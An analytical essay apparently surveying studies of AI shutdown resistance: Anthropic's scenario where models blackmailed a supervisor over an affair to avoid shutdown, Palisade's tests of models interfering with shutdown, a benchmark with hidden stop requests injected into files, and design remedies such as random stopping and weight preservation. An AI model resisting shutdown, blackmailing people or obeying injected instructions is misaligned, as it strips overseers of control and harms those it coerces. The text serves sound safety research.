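In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which models read the emails of a fictional company. Thorstad recounts that Claude could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In a version where the model's replacement would also pursue a different goal, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs, and three other leading models did so in about 80%. Anthropic's text, reprinted as study material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), reports some harmful behaviour in models from every major developer tested, but no known cases in real use.

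The high rates don't establish that the models valued their own survival. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as weak but positive. It notes that blackmail was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, and that models sometimes argued from the company's interests. Any agent whose goals extend past its shutdown also has a reason to resist being replaced by one with a different goal, as in the tree-planting example.

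The models might also have been role-playing in a scenario that was obviously fictional. On the simplest version of this explanation, Claude Opus 4 should have blackmailed the supervisor more often when it stated that the scenario was a test than when it stated that the scenario was real. Instead, it did so in only 6.5% of the runs in which it called the scenario a test, and in 55.1% of those in which it called the scenario real. But these statements may not show how the model actually treated the scenario, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the models were role-playing.

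Palisade Research, a nonprofit, tested how models respond to shutdown without using an emotional story. Its researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early trials when it was not told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it was.

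Palisade later tested 13 models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply. An instruction in the user's message lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, and in 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

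Other accounts give higher figures. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that Grok 4 resisted shutdown about 90% of the time despite a strong instruction not to, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites a maximum of 97% in Palisade's tests. Results varied considerably with the wording and position of the instruction, so no single percentage describes how often a model resists shutdown. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

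Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models also had orders to finish the problems. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, which should have increased resistance in a model that valued its own survival. The results are more consistent with an agent seeking more steps to finish its task than with one trying to avoid replacement. Ambiguity explains less of Grok 4's behaviour, because Grok 4 often resisted even when the instruction was fairly clear.

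Swapping the model's role can separate these motives. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which a model decides whether to replace existing software, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. If the model stresses the drawbacks of switching only when it would be replaced, the task itself can't explain the difference.

### Requests to stop in the middle of a task

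In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with more ordinary interruptions. They took recorded coding sessions, cut them off at various points and inserted a request to stop. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm who sent the request. Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in sessions recorded from real developers.

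They also ran a smaller test without the signature check. Separately, they hid stop requests in files and query results that the model read while working. Here, obeying was a mistake because the requests didn't come from the operator. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a hidden request (out of 32) |
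|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

A model that rarely obeys false requests to stop may also ignore genuine ones if it cannot check who sent them. Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of the trials without such a check but in none of the trials with one, so its failures may have come from being unable to verify the sender.

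Doubt doesn't explain every case, since 61% of the failures in the real developer sessions came after the model had confirmed the signature. Models gave reasons that included unfinished work and the priority of the task. When one order to stop mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, Kimi K3 hurried to finish, much like the agents with context anxiety. Such explanations don't establish a model's motive, but they point to unfinished tasks more than to survival.

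On one benchmark, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of sessions. On Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked near the middle, so there was no general end-of-task effect. The models were also responding to recordings, and on the two benchmarks the software didn't carry out their commands.

These experiments measure whether a model prevents or delays a shutdown, not whether it takes less care once shutdown is certain, so none of them directly tests the final-period argument. In a direct test, researchers would announce a stop that the agent can't change, let it do a few more steps of ordinary work, and compare those steps with the same work in a session that continues. Checking for hidden problems that appear only after the stop would show whether the agent had begun to neglect what happens afterwards.

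### Comparing the responses

Designers can reduce these problems in several ways, but each depends on what the agent values. The last column assumes that the indifferent agent's goals end at the stop.

| Response | Goals end at the stop | Goals outlast the stop | Indifferent to when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the date | Prevents a planned burst of damage at the end | May make it prepare earlier | Prevents a planned burst of damage at the end |
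| Stop at random | Removes the known last step, but not the reason to prolong the run | May make it prepare earlier | Removes the known last step |
| Settle rewards after the end | Works if training counts the settlement | Works if the settlement affects something it values | Works if training counts the settlement |
| Narrow permissions near the end | Limits what it can do | Limits what it can do | Limits what it can do |
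| Make commitments to retired models | No effect | Helps if it values what the developer promises | No effect |

Withholding the shutdown date works only while the agent has no other clues to it. It can also backfire if the agent cares about what happens after the shutdown. If the tree planter knows it has five days, it can train volunteers on any of them, but if it might be shut down tomorrow, it has a reason to train them today. It has the same reason to hurry preparations that the operator would not want.

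Random stopping and indifference to shutdown complement each other. If the chance of stopping is constant at every step, the agent can't know in advance which step will be its last, and an indifferent agent won't give up reward to reduce that chance.

In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered a similar problem among police and other law enforcers. They proposed that an official should post a bond when taking the job and get it back at retirement unless caught in misconduct. The official then has something to lose even on the last day. In the machine example, the five hot runs at the end gain the agent 15 points. If an inspection detects them half the time, the penalty must exceed 30 points to deter the agent.

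A retired official can spend a refund, but a refund that arrives after shutdown is of no use to an agent whose goals end there. During training, the developer can solve this by inspecting the results, then adding the reward or penalty to the agent's return, like a terminal value. The agent can then learn to be careful at the end, even if it receives no reward in deployment.

Narrower permissions limit the agent whatever its motives, so they are useful when the designer is unsure of those motives. But the agent can infer from a sudden loss of permissions that the end is near. If it can foresee the restriction, it may also act earlier, as the agent in the points game did when the rules banned a late gamble. Restricting irreversible actions throughout the run avoids both problems. The agent still needs enough access at the end to save its work and hand it over.

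In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models about their preferences before retiring them. Such a promise could matter to an agent that values its future operation. Suppose it values this at 100 points and would lose 30 points by resisting shutdown. If it expects an 80% chance of being run again, it would lose only 20 points on average by being shut down, so resisting is no longer worthwhile.

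Preserving the weights, however, doesn't guarantee that anyone will run the model again. It also wouldn't satisfy the tree-planting agent, because the model can't plant trees while its weights are in storage. That agent would need a credible promise that someone will continue the planting. Any such promise depends on the agent's trust in the developer, and false deadlines and overstated limits could weaken that trust.
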